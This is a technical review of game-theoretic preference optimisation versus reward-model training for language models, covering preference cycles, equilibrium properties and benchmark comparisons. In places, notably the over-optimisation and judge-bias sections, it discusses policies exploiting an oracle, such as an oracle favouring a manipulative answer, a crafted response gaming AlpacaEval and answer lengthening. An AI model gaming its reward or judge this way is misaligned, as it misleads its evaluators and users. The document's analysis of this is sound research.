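Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with five labellers and three responses, here called D, E and F. Two labellers rank them D, E, F, and three rank them F, D, E. All five therefore prefer D to E, and F beats both D and E by three votes to two. Assume that the dataset covers the three pairs equally and that the KL penalty is negligible.

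Optimizing against a reward model selects D, because the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 70% for D, 60% for F and 20% for E. The fitted scores imply that D beats F 58% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

A pairwise preference model can store the three win rates separately. F beats every alternative, so the equilibrium policy always answers F.

Direct learning can lead to either D or F, depending on where the pairs come from. IPO on the fixed dataset finds D, the best reply to the dataset's responses. INPO keeps collecting preferences on pairs from the current policy. E soon becomes rare, and once D is compared mostly with F, the policy moves to F.

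The majorities in this example contain no cycle, so scores that rank F above D and D above E would predict every majority correctly. Bradley-Terry training does not produce such scores because it also has to fit the sizes of the margins.

Liu and colleagues also consider scores that only have to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, these preferences put the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order work. A cycle would require a response to score higher than itself. Checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. If y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃ in a longer cycle, either y₃ beats y₁ and these three form a cycle, or y₁ beats y₃ and skipping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle.

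### What a cycle costs a reward model

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) measure how badly scores fit preferences. They treat a reward model as a representation of each response followed by a function that turns the representation into a score. The model's loss above the lowest possible value then splits into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when the representation merges responses that people would distinguish. The *agreement cost* arises when no scores can reproduce the win rates between the responses that remain distinct.

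Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but a reward model's log-odds are differences between scores, which always add up to zero around a cycle. The best reward model therefore scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.057, or about 9%, above the minimum. A pairwise model with the same representation could predict all three win rates, so replacing the score with a pairwise prediction would remove exactly this extra loss. Dong and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO.

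They also argue that a richer representation can make a reward model worse, because it separates more responses and so exposes more cycles. In their experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate size. But if the richer representation keeps all the information in the coarser one, every reward function available before is still available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Any increase must come from imperfect fitting, limits on the allowed scores, or a larger representation that omits some of the information in the smaller one.

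### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues, in work accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, calculate how often majorities form a cycle when each of m labellers ranks n responses. Under *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely. Under the *Luce model*, each response has a positive weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. In both cases, with at least three labellers and weights within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle is at least

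1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

If three labellers each rank the responses independently and uniformly at random (impartial culture), any given three responses form a majority cycle with probability 1/18. Sixty responses can be split into 20 separate groups of three, which form cycles independently, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 68%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%.

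The theorem describes the majority verdicts of a fixed panel of labellers, not the preferences of the population the panel comes from. It therefore supports a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will fail to represent human preferences. Under the Luce model, a random labeller prefers a response with weight λ to one with weight λ′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′). This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score, so the population's preferences have no cycles, and a reward model fitted to enough labellers would be correct. The cycles appear because the panel is a small sample. If the weights differ and the number of responses stays fixed, they disappear as the panel grows.

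### When the equilibrium mixes responses

Preferences can contain a cycle without the equilibrium being mixed. Liu and colleagues give a game in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth response.

They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other (a Condorcet winner). Otherwise the policy has to mix at least three responses, since an opponent could beat any single one. In their ranking models with n responses and m labellers, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is 1/√n for three labellers and 1/n for any even number of at least four. These results concern panels of fixed size, so they do not show that Condorcet winners are rare in a large population.

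Liu and colleagues present mixing among responses as a way to preserve minority preferences. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another in one pair and is indifferent in the other two pairs, and the three preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three responses 30%, 35% and 35% of the time. A reward maximiser always gives the same response, and switches entirely to another if the 30% group grows to just over a third.

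This contrast depends on having no KL penalty. The fitted rewards in the example are nearly equal, so with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the reward-model pipeline produces the three responses about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training before full convergence, so in practice the policy collapses only partially onto one response.

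Mixing also protects minorities only when majority preferences conflict. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer and never the one the other 49% prefer. Even within a cycle, the equilibrium can exclude a response. Liu and colleagues construct a four-response cycle whose only equilibrium gives three of the responses a third of the time each and never gives the fourth.

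### Smith consistency and preference matching

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu et al., 2025) examines which equilibrium properties depend on using the win rate as the payoff. It replaces the preference probability P with Ψ(P), for a general function Ψ, and leaves out the KL penalty.

The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A method is *Smith consistent* if its solution gives only responses from this set. The ordinary preference game has this property. If a policy sometimes gave a response from outside the set, an opponent could copy only the part of the policy inside the set, which would tie against that part and beat the rest.

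Provided that Ψ is continuous at 1/2 and no pair is tied, Shi and colleagues prove that the game is Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

Under the first condition, one player's gain relative to a tie equals the other's loss. Under the second, losing a comparison is worse than tying. Many payoffs meet both conditions, including the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). The choice of payoff affects how often the policy gives each response. In the cyclic game with responses A, B and C, log-odds payoffs change the equilibrium shares from 29%, 14% and 57% to 25%, 12% and 64%.

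This tolerance also applies to some errors in a learned preference model. If a Condorcet winner exists, the model can misjudge every margin and still lead to the right response, as long as it correctly predicts that the winner is preferred to every other response. But Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. The policy can then give responses outside the Smith set. Averaging over both orders fixes this as well as order bias.

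*Preference matching* is a stricter standard for diversity. Under the Bradley-Terry model it requires π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), so if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the policy gives that answer 51% of the time. Reward maximisation and the original game don't meet this standard, because the policies they produce always give the majority's answer.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff cannot solve the problem in general. They consider payoffs that depend smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the target policy, which comparisons reveal under Bradley-Terry, but not on the number of possible responses. No such payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every target. A payoff that depends on the number of responses can, but for text that number is huge and unknown.

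The proof does not cover games with a KL penalty. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the log-odds payoff is the difference between two rewards. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium is exactly the target, π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). The reward-model pipeline has the same solution at β = 1, so the match comes from the penalty rather than the game. If the reference policy were a language model, its probabilities would shift the result away from the target.

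### When Bradley-Terry holds

If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the original game and reward maximisation pick the same response, as they do when the oracle is a reward model. Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of responses without ties. In this case the game represents nothing that a reward model can't, and for 100 responses a general pairwise model has to estimate 4,950 separate win rates, while a reward model has to estimate 99 score differences.

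The agreement between reward and win rate requires a policy that can put all its probability on the best response. Munos and colleagues note that the two can otherwise favour different policies, even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. Suppose that one available policy always gives a response with reward 0, and another gives a response with reward 10 a fifth of the time and reward −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.2, but wins only about 42% of comparisons with the first. A developer who wants occasional excellent answers would still choose the second policy over the one that wins most comparisons.

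A KL penalty also makes the reward-model policy differ from the equilibrium policy, because differences in reward are unbounded while win rates stay between 0 and 1. A difference between the two trained policies is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences.

### How cyclic real preferences are

Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals hold cyclic preferences. In a population, cycles can arise from disagreement alone, even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 3, 1, and a third in the order 3, 1, 2, then two-thirds prefer 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also cite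 a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found a real cycle in a large electorate.

Language-model judges fairly often produce intransitive preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for Llama 3 8B on responses from two preference datasets, with the order of presentation varied. A judge that flipped a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Some of Llama's cycles could be due to chance, where responses were nearly tied.

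In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeat each comparison to try to separate random inconsistency from systematic inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice, comparing city populations, and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. They used four prompt wordings and presented the items in both orders. If a judge has one score per item plus independent random noise, and it prefers A to B and B to C, then it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

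This is strong evidence against Bradley-Terry as a description of these judges, but it does not measure how often their preferences form cycles. A judge that prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 70% violates Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle. Chawla and colleagues show one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

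One proposed explanation is that a model can behave like a population, drawing on several consistent rankings. When a mixture of rankings was fitted to the car task, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for pooled human answers. A mixture often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed only one ranking, so mixtures do not account for every violation.

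Violations also appeared in the comparisons of populations and half-lives, which have correct answers. An inconsistency there is a mistake, and a game that uses such a judge would preserve the mistake as if it were a preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and then fits a Bradley-Terry model. This makes sense for errors, but it would also remove evidence of a real conflict between groups of people.

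None of these studies measures how often majority preferences over a language model's answers form cycles. A developer would need that figure to judge how much a scalar reward fails to capture.

### What developers can test and reuse

A reward model gives each response a single score. Developers can test the model on held-out comparisons before training a policy, use it to pick the best of several samples, and apply it to responses from a later policy. If the final policy flatters users, they can compare the model's scores for flattering and plain answers to see whether the reward model caused the problem.

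A pairwise preference model is also a separate component that developers can test. But comparing many samples in pairs is costly, and the results may not give a single ranking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, reduce this cost with a model that processes each response once and produces both a score and a vector. The log-odds of y beating y′ are

r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′,

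where v and v′ are the two vectors and the matrix W changes sign when transposed. The scores express an overall ranking and the vectors express cycles. The scores are needed because a model that uses only vectors of a fixed size cannot represent every cycle together with a response that beats all its members. On RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, the combined model built on Gemma 2B improved on the baselines by 1.23%, which suggests that the cyclic part adds little there.

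Direct methods produce no such component. They need new comparisons of the current policy's responses in every round, and a developer who finds a fault can only query the oracle again or examine the policy. At an exact regularised equilibrium, the developer can calculate each response's win rate against the final policy from that policy's log-ratios to the reference policy, but not the probability that one given response beats another.

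| | Reward model, then optimisation | Pairwise model, then game solving | Direct equilibrium learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences it can use | Those that follow from one score per response | Any | Any that the oracle can express |
| Ranking 64 responses | 64 scores | Up to 2,016 comparisons | New queries to the oracle |
| What developers can test before training the policy | The reward model | The preference model | The oracle |
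| New comparisons during training | None, unless developers refit the reward model | None, unless developers refit the preference model | In every round |

The last column describes training in which people answer the comparisons. In most experiments a trained model answers them instead, and developers can test and reuse that model too.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy trained directly on preferences still optimises against an oracle, so it can learn whatever the oracle wrongly prefers, although Munos and colleagues suggest that this approach could avoid reward hacking. Even if the oracle favours the wrong answers only slightly, as in the example of longer answers, the original game's equilibrium can give them every time. The KL penalty limits this error.

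With that penalty, the game limits the damage from very confident errors more than a reward model does. Suppose the oracle wrongly prefers a manipulative answer to an ordinary one 99.9% of the time, ordinary answers tie with one another, and the reference policy gives a manipulative answer 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives the manipulative answer about 13% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model with the same preferences and β would lead to a policy that almost always gives it. The manipulative answer's reward advantage is about 6.9, while its win-rate advantage in the game cannot exceed 0.5 here.

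Refitting the oracle on new responses can correct errors. But Dong and colleagues show that when a developer repeatedly refits a reward model and shifts the responses towards higher rewards, neither the representation's error nor the share of cyclic triples necessarily falls from one round to the next.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a different game to find the comparisons that most need human labels. They train several preference models and measure how much their predictions vary. The game is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the other reacts. One language model, the *Leader*, answers a prompt. A second, the *Follower*, sees that answer and writes an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible. The Leader learns to give answers that make this difficult. KL penalties keep both players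 near their reference policies, which helps preserve response quality.

The Leader must also learn because, against a fixed Leader, the Follower might find only weaknesses specific to that Leader's answers. With penalties on both players, the game has a unique equilibrium, and Formenti and colleagues prove that their tabular algorithm's final policies converge to it linearly. Their small experiments used a synthetic oracle instead of human judgement. Compared with the reference policies, the trained policies produced more comparisons on which the preference models disagreed strongly with one another and, on average, chose the wrong response.

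Disagreement between preference models is only a proxy for error. If two models give a response a 90% chance of winning and two give it 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the comparison stands out. But if all four give it 90% and people would choose the other response, the variance is zero and does not direct the search to the mistake. Models trained on the same comparisons may well share such errors.

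## Measured results against reward-model training

The convergence theorems assume conditions that trained networks rarely meet, so only experiments can show whether preference games produce better language models than reward-based training. Most published results favour the game methods, sometimes by wide margins. But few experiments isolate the cause of the gains, and in those that come closest, the gains seem to come more from the loss function, the tuning and the training data than from the equilibrium.

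### The experiments and their tests

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented practical DNO from its published description, using runs from the second half of 2024. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNPO, which extends INPO to a game with several opponents, usually earlier versions of the policy.

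| Method | Starting model | Source of the labels | Reward-based baselines | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (2024) | Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | A reward model or a pairwise preference model | Iterative DPO | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MPO (2025) | Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | Pairwise preference models | PPO and iterative DPO, for Llama only | A safety cost model and GPT-4o; benchmark scores for Llama |
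| EGPO (2025) | Gemma 2 2B after supervised fine-tuning | A trained preference model | None | The same preference model |
| MNPO (2025) | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | One or more reward models | DPO and SimPO | GPT-5-mini |
| DNO, re-implemented (2024 runs) | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4o's ratings | Offline DPO | GPT-4o |
| DENPO (2026) | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | A reward model | XPO | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo |

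None of the trained models has more than nine billion parameters, and all are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

The most common test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed reference model. Judges tend to favour long answers, so most papers report a *length-controlled* win rate, a regression estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled unless stated otherwise. Arena-Hard has 500 mostly technical questions and also uses a judge to compare answers with those of a fixed reference model. For a raw win rate near 50%, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard.

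### Gains from labels without cycles

Zhang and colleagues trained INPO for three rounds and compared it with iterative DPO and SPPO. They trained both INPO and iterative DPO on labels from a reward model and, separately, on labels from a pairwise preference model.

| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
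| INPO without the KL penalty | Reward model | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO without the KL penalty | Preference model | 41.6% | 36.5% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

With reward-model labels, INPO scores 9.3 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval and 10.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. Modelling cyclic preferences cannot explain this lead, because a reward model's labels contain no cycles.

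The loss function is a more likely cause. For each prompt, training used the highest-reward response as the winner and the lowest-reward response as the loser. With such one-sided labels, INPO's squared loss has a finite target, but the DPO loss does not.

Tuning may also have contributed, because Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO but followed the published implementations of iterative DPO and SPPO.

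INPO also led in later experiments with reward-model labels, by varying amounts. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, INPO scored 45.8% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the reward-based method XPO scored 40.8%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of about half a point, so the lead is unlikely to come from a lucky run. But the researchers tried four step sizes for INPO and reported only one configuration of XPO.

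INPO's lead over DPO was much smaller on Gemma 2 9B. Wu, Huang and colleagues report 56.1% for INPO and 54.4% for DPO on AlpacaEval, and 48.0% and 45.6%, respectively, on Arena-Hard. Both differences are close to one standard error.

INPO's lead also depended on the starting model. When Zhang and colleagues began with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, INPO reached 41.8% on AlpacaEval, SPPO 39.2%, and iterative DPO with preference-model labels 35.4%. INPO's lead over iterative DPO fell from 14.1 points to 6.4. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model had less room to improve because its developers had already trained it on human preferences.

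### What a pairwise preference model adds

Using labels from the preference model instead of the reward model raised INPO's AlpacaEval score by 5 points and iterative DPO's by 0.2. On Arena-Hard, iterative DPO gained more than INPO, 5.4 points to 3.1. If the preference model's advantage came from preference cycles that only a game method can use, INPO should have gained more on both tests.

The way Zhang and colleagues selected pairs makes that explanation even less likely. They ran a knockout tournament and discarded a pair whenever the overall loser beat the overall winner in the final match. The loser had already lost its first match, either to the winner or to a response that the winner beat, directly or through one other response. The results therefore form a cycle, unless a match was tied or the judge contradicted itself on the same pair. Discarding these pairs left the clearest cycles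 in the tournament out of the training data.

A simpler explanation is accuracy, since Ye and colleagues found a pairwise model more accurate than a reward model on reasoning comparisons.

The MPO experiments come closer to holding accuracy constant. Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise preference model and a reward model on the same data, and the two models' accuracies differ by less than two percentage points in all four categories of RewardBench, a test of such models. The researchers then fine-tuned the same Llama 3 8B model with MPO, using the preference model, and with PPO and iterative DPO, using the reward model. MPO scored highest and PPO lowest on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that draws on real user queries and existing test questions.

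This is a direct comparison with the standard two-stage pipeline, but the baselines had little tuning. Wang and colleagues used mostly default settings for both PPO and iterative DPO, changing a few of PPO's to match MPO. Iterative DPO improved when it chose from eight samples instead of four, so its result depends on how much computation it uses.

### The teacher in Direct Nash Optimization

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues reported that DNO brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after six rounds. GPT-4 Turbo was the teacher, the source of the ratings and the opponent. In a smaller three-round run, DNO reached a raw win rate of 25%, compared with 18% for offline DPO.

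The re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o in place of GPT-4 Turbo and ran for three rounds. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Offline DPO reached 37.0% with Llama and 7.1% with Mistral. These figures are not comparable with the 2024 result because the judge and opponent were different.

GPT-4o also wrote the teacher's responses. Tsai and colleagues tested the effect of these and other parts of the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, in a separate set of runs:

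| Version of DNO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Keep only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Always label the teacher's response the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

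Without the teacher's responses, the score falls by 6.9 points, to almost exactly the level of offline DPO. That is still 5.3 points above the starting model. This suggests that imitating a stronger model accounts for about half of DNO's improvement, although the runs with and without the teacher also trained on different numbers of pairs. The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a run from that same checkpoint.

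The raw win rates support the full procedure less strongly, because two of the reduced versions come within a point of it and another slightly exceeds it. Most of the difference comes from the length adjustment, which raises the score of the version with the longest answers and lowers all the others. A correction for a judge's bias toward long answers would normally do the reverse. Tsai and colleagues caution that they have not validated the adjustment for answers this long.

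Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could also have affected the scores. Three runs with nominally the same number of samples and the same rating margin scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest-scoring run used separate training scripts with a step limit, so the spread is not purely noise, but it is still as large as most of the effects in the table.

Other details of the procedure mattered less. The score varied by only 2.1 points between one and seven samples per prompt, with no clear trend. Raising the minimum rating margin from one to five points also made little difference, even though it cut the number of selected pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800. A clearer effect would have supported the theory behind practical DNO, which relies on large margins to justify its simplified loss.

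The ratings do not have to come from a proprietary model. The 8B model kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B was the rater, and Mistral 7B kept 82% with Mistral Large. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs, so the result applies only to the rating step.

### Self-play and head-to-head results

Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on safety. They trained Gemma 2B for three rounds and scored its answers with a separate cost model, where a lower cost means a safer answer. They also trained a version without self-play on the same number of prompts.

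| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost on HH-Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

The version without self-play performed about as well at the end as MPO did after one round, when MPO had used a third of the prompts. Self-play also helped in comparisons judged by GPT-4o. After three rounds, MPO's answers beat the starting model's 79.5% of the time and lost 9.6% of the time. Answers from the version without self-play won only 30.1% of the time and tied more than half the time.

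Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent. Two other effects could also explain the results. Once a policy beats a fixed opponent almost every time, its win rate can barely rise, so the training signal is weak. MPO also replaces the reference policy whenever it replaces the opponent, which lets the policy move further from the starting model. In a separate test, keeping the reference fixed made MPO worse. The results support replacing both the opponent and the reference during training, but they don't show that the policy approached an equilibrium.

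Zhou and colleagues compared game methods with one another. They trained each method for ten epochs on safety prompts, chose its two best checkpoints by win rate against the reference policy, and played these against the other methods' checkpoints. EGPO's two checkpoints beat the reference policy 76.9% and 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the best checkpoint of online mirror descent, 72.9% for that of Nash-MD and 71.9% for that of MPO. EGPO also won every head-to-head match, though it beat MPO only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time.

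The experiment used the same preference model to provide the training signal, select checkpoints and score the matches. As in the COMAL experiments, the results therefore measure optimisation against a given oracle, not whether people would prefer the answers. The experiment also has no reward-based baseline.

MPO does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beats Nash-MD in all four direct matches, winning 50.8% to 53.6% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues describe this as non-transitive behaviour, but their results contain no cycle. Every pairing fits a single order from strongest to weakest: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, online mirror descent, a second version of online IPO, an older version of Nash-MD, and the reference.

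The pattern doesn't contradict the Bradley-Terry model either, because each win rate is an average over many prompts. Suppose one policy's responses have a scalar reward 1.5 above the reference's on every prompt, while another's are 5 above on half the prompts and 0.4 above on the rest. Under Bradley-Terry, the first policy beats the reference 82% of the time and the second 80%, but the second beats the first 61% of the time.

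### Step sizes, penalties and implementation

Implementation can affect results as much as the choice of method. Zhou and colleagues tested two implementations of Nash-MD that aim at the same equilibrium. One took single gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss and won about 73% of the time against the reference. The other used the older policy-gradient method from a standard software library and won about 55% of the time.

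MPO shows a similar effect. In theory, Wang and colleagues could either add the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term or subtract it from the reward. When they subtracted it from the reward, with a coefficient one tenth as large, three rounds of training reduced the cost on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to only −4.81, compared with −11.38 when the penalty was a separate loss term. The −4.81 result is barely better than that of MPO without self-play.

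Without its KL penalty, INPO targets the same mirror descent step as SPPO, apart from the step size. It still scored 8.8 points higher on AlpacaEval with the same preference model. The only other differences are in how the two methods select pairs and estimate the step.

The step size alone can ruin a run. In the DENPO experiments, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports these averages over three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge:

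| Method | Step size η | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| INPO | 133 | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 1,067 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO has no advantage over INPO at the smaller step size, but at the larger one INPO falls below the starting model while DENPO reaches its best score. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. INPO does best at the smallest of the four step sizes and DENPO at the largest, so the best setting for either may lie outside the tested range.

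The KL penalty has a smaller effect in INPO. Removing it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.2 points with reward-model labels and by 1.0 with preference-model labels. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found mostly larger gains when they added a penalty to SPPO's loss, which has none. Mistral 7B rose from 28.5% to 35.4%, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38.8% to 43.7%, and Gemma 2B from 50.5% to 51.8%. They tuned the type and strength of the penalty, which probably helped.

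The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. On the Mistral and Llama models, the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), raised the raw win rate. The reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalises the policy for assigning low probability to responses that the reference policy produces, and it shortened the answers. A combination of the two worked best on Mistral.

MNPO's additional opponents brought modest gains over INPO. In the study by Wu, Huang and colleagues, the version that plays against its own earlier policies scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval and 52.3% on Arena-Hard, which is 1.2 and 4.2 points more than INPO. Neither lead reaches two standard errors if the evaluations are treated as independent. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, MNPO scored 3.3% and every baseline scored zero, a difference of one problem out of 30.

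A version with three players, each trained on a different reward model, scored highest on AlpacaEval, at 59.6%. Because the players optimize different rewards, the game is no longer constant-sum and the equilibrium guarantees do not apply.

### Judges, length and tests with correct answers

Scores from different papers are not on the same scale. The open model Tulu 2 DPO 70B scores 21.2% on AlpacaEval in the INPO paper, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 8.8% in the MNPO paper, which uses GPT-5-mini. In the DENPO experiments, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised INPO's score from 45.8% to 53.7%.

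A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the opponents. Tsai and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues on *preference leakage*, a judge's bias towards models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge and the data generator were the same model, and 3% to 9% when they only belonged to the same family. These figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to correct DNO's results, but some of DNO's gain may come from resembling GPT-4o.

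Length control doesn't remove every such weakness. Tsai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving the same specially crafted response to every question scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In their own main runs, the average answer grew from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral. Longer answers can be more informative, but a policy that exploits the judge would also produce this growth.

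Differences are much smaller on tests with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues ran six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness and precise instructions. Starting from the supervised model, INPO averaged 60.0% and iterative DPO 58.8%, a gap of 1.2 points compared with 14.1 on AlpacaEval. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, INPO's average barely changed, ending at 57.9%, and its score on precise instructions fell from 47.6% to 42.6%. The large gains are therefore mostly in what judges prefer, which is also what the methods train for.

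### Fresh data, the loss or the equilibrium

Sampling new responses in every round explains part of the improvement over offline training, but reward-based methods can also sample this way. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yunhao Tang and colleagues that identifies on-policy sampling as the deciding factor in why online methods do better. A 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the data only every few updates works about as well as refreshing it continuously. INPO's comparison with iterative DPO is more informative than DNO's comparison with offline DPO because both INPO and iterative DPO sample new responses in each round.

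Tsai and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the effect of fresh data in DNO from the effect of the teacher, but they did not run it. They would train offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates as the full DNO procedure, and compare the results.

Well-tuned reward-based baselines would also improve the comparison. The researchers report that the better of two learning rates raised win rates by 5 to 10 points, a gain as large as many published leads. Their runs of SPPO and online DPO finished below the starting model after little tuning, and they draw no conclusions about those methods. SimPO, a reward-based variant of DPO that needs no reference policy, reached 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. INPO reached 41.8% from the same model with the same judge and opponent. The two used different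 training data, so the scores don't establish that SimPO is better, but they show that a reward-based method can exceed iterative DPO's 35.4%.

None of these results measures how close a language model is to equilibrium, since win rates against a fixed opponent do not determine the duality gap. In matches run by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO beat one checkpoint of online mirror descent 57.9% of the time, so that checkpoint's duality gap in the original game is at least 0.158. A developer could get a tighter estimate by freezing the final policy and training a new opponent to beat it, using the same oracle.

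Testing the average policy, a mixture of saved checkpoints, would take fewer resources. After three rounds, a developer could run the mixture and the last checkpoint against the same trained opponents and compare the results. Matches between a method's own checkpoints would also reveal cycling, which rising scores against a fixed opponent can hide. Tsai and colleagues did not test the mixture, although DNO's convergence guarantee covers only that policy.

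To test whether general preferences matter, researchers would need prompts on which people's majority preferences form cycles. If modelling cycles is useful, a game method's lead over an equally well-tuned reward-based method should be larger on those prompts than on others. The judges would have to be people from the same population, not language models.
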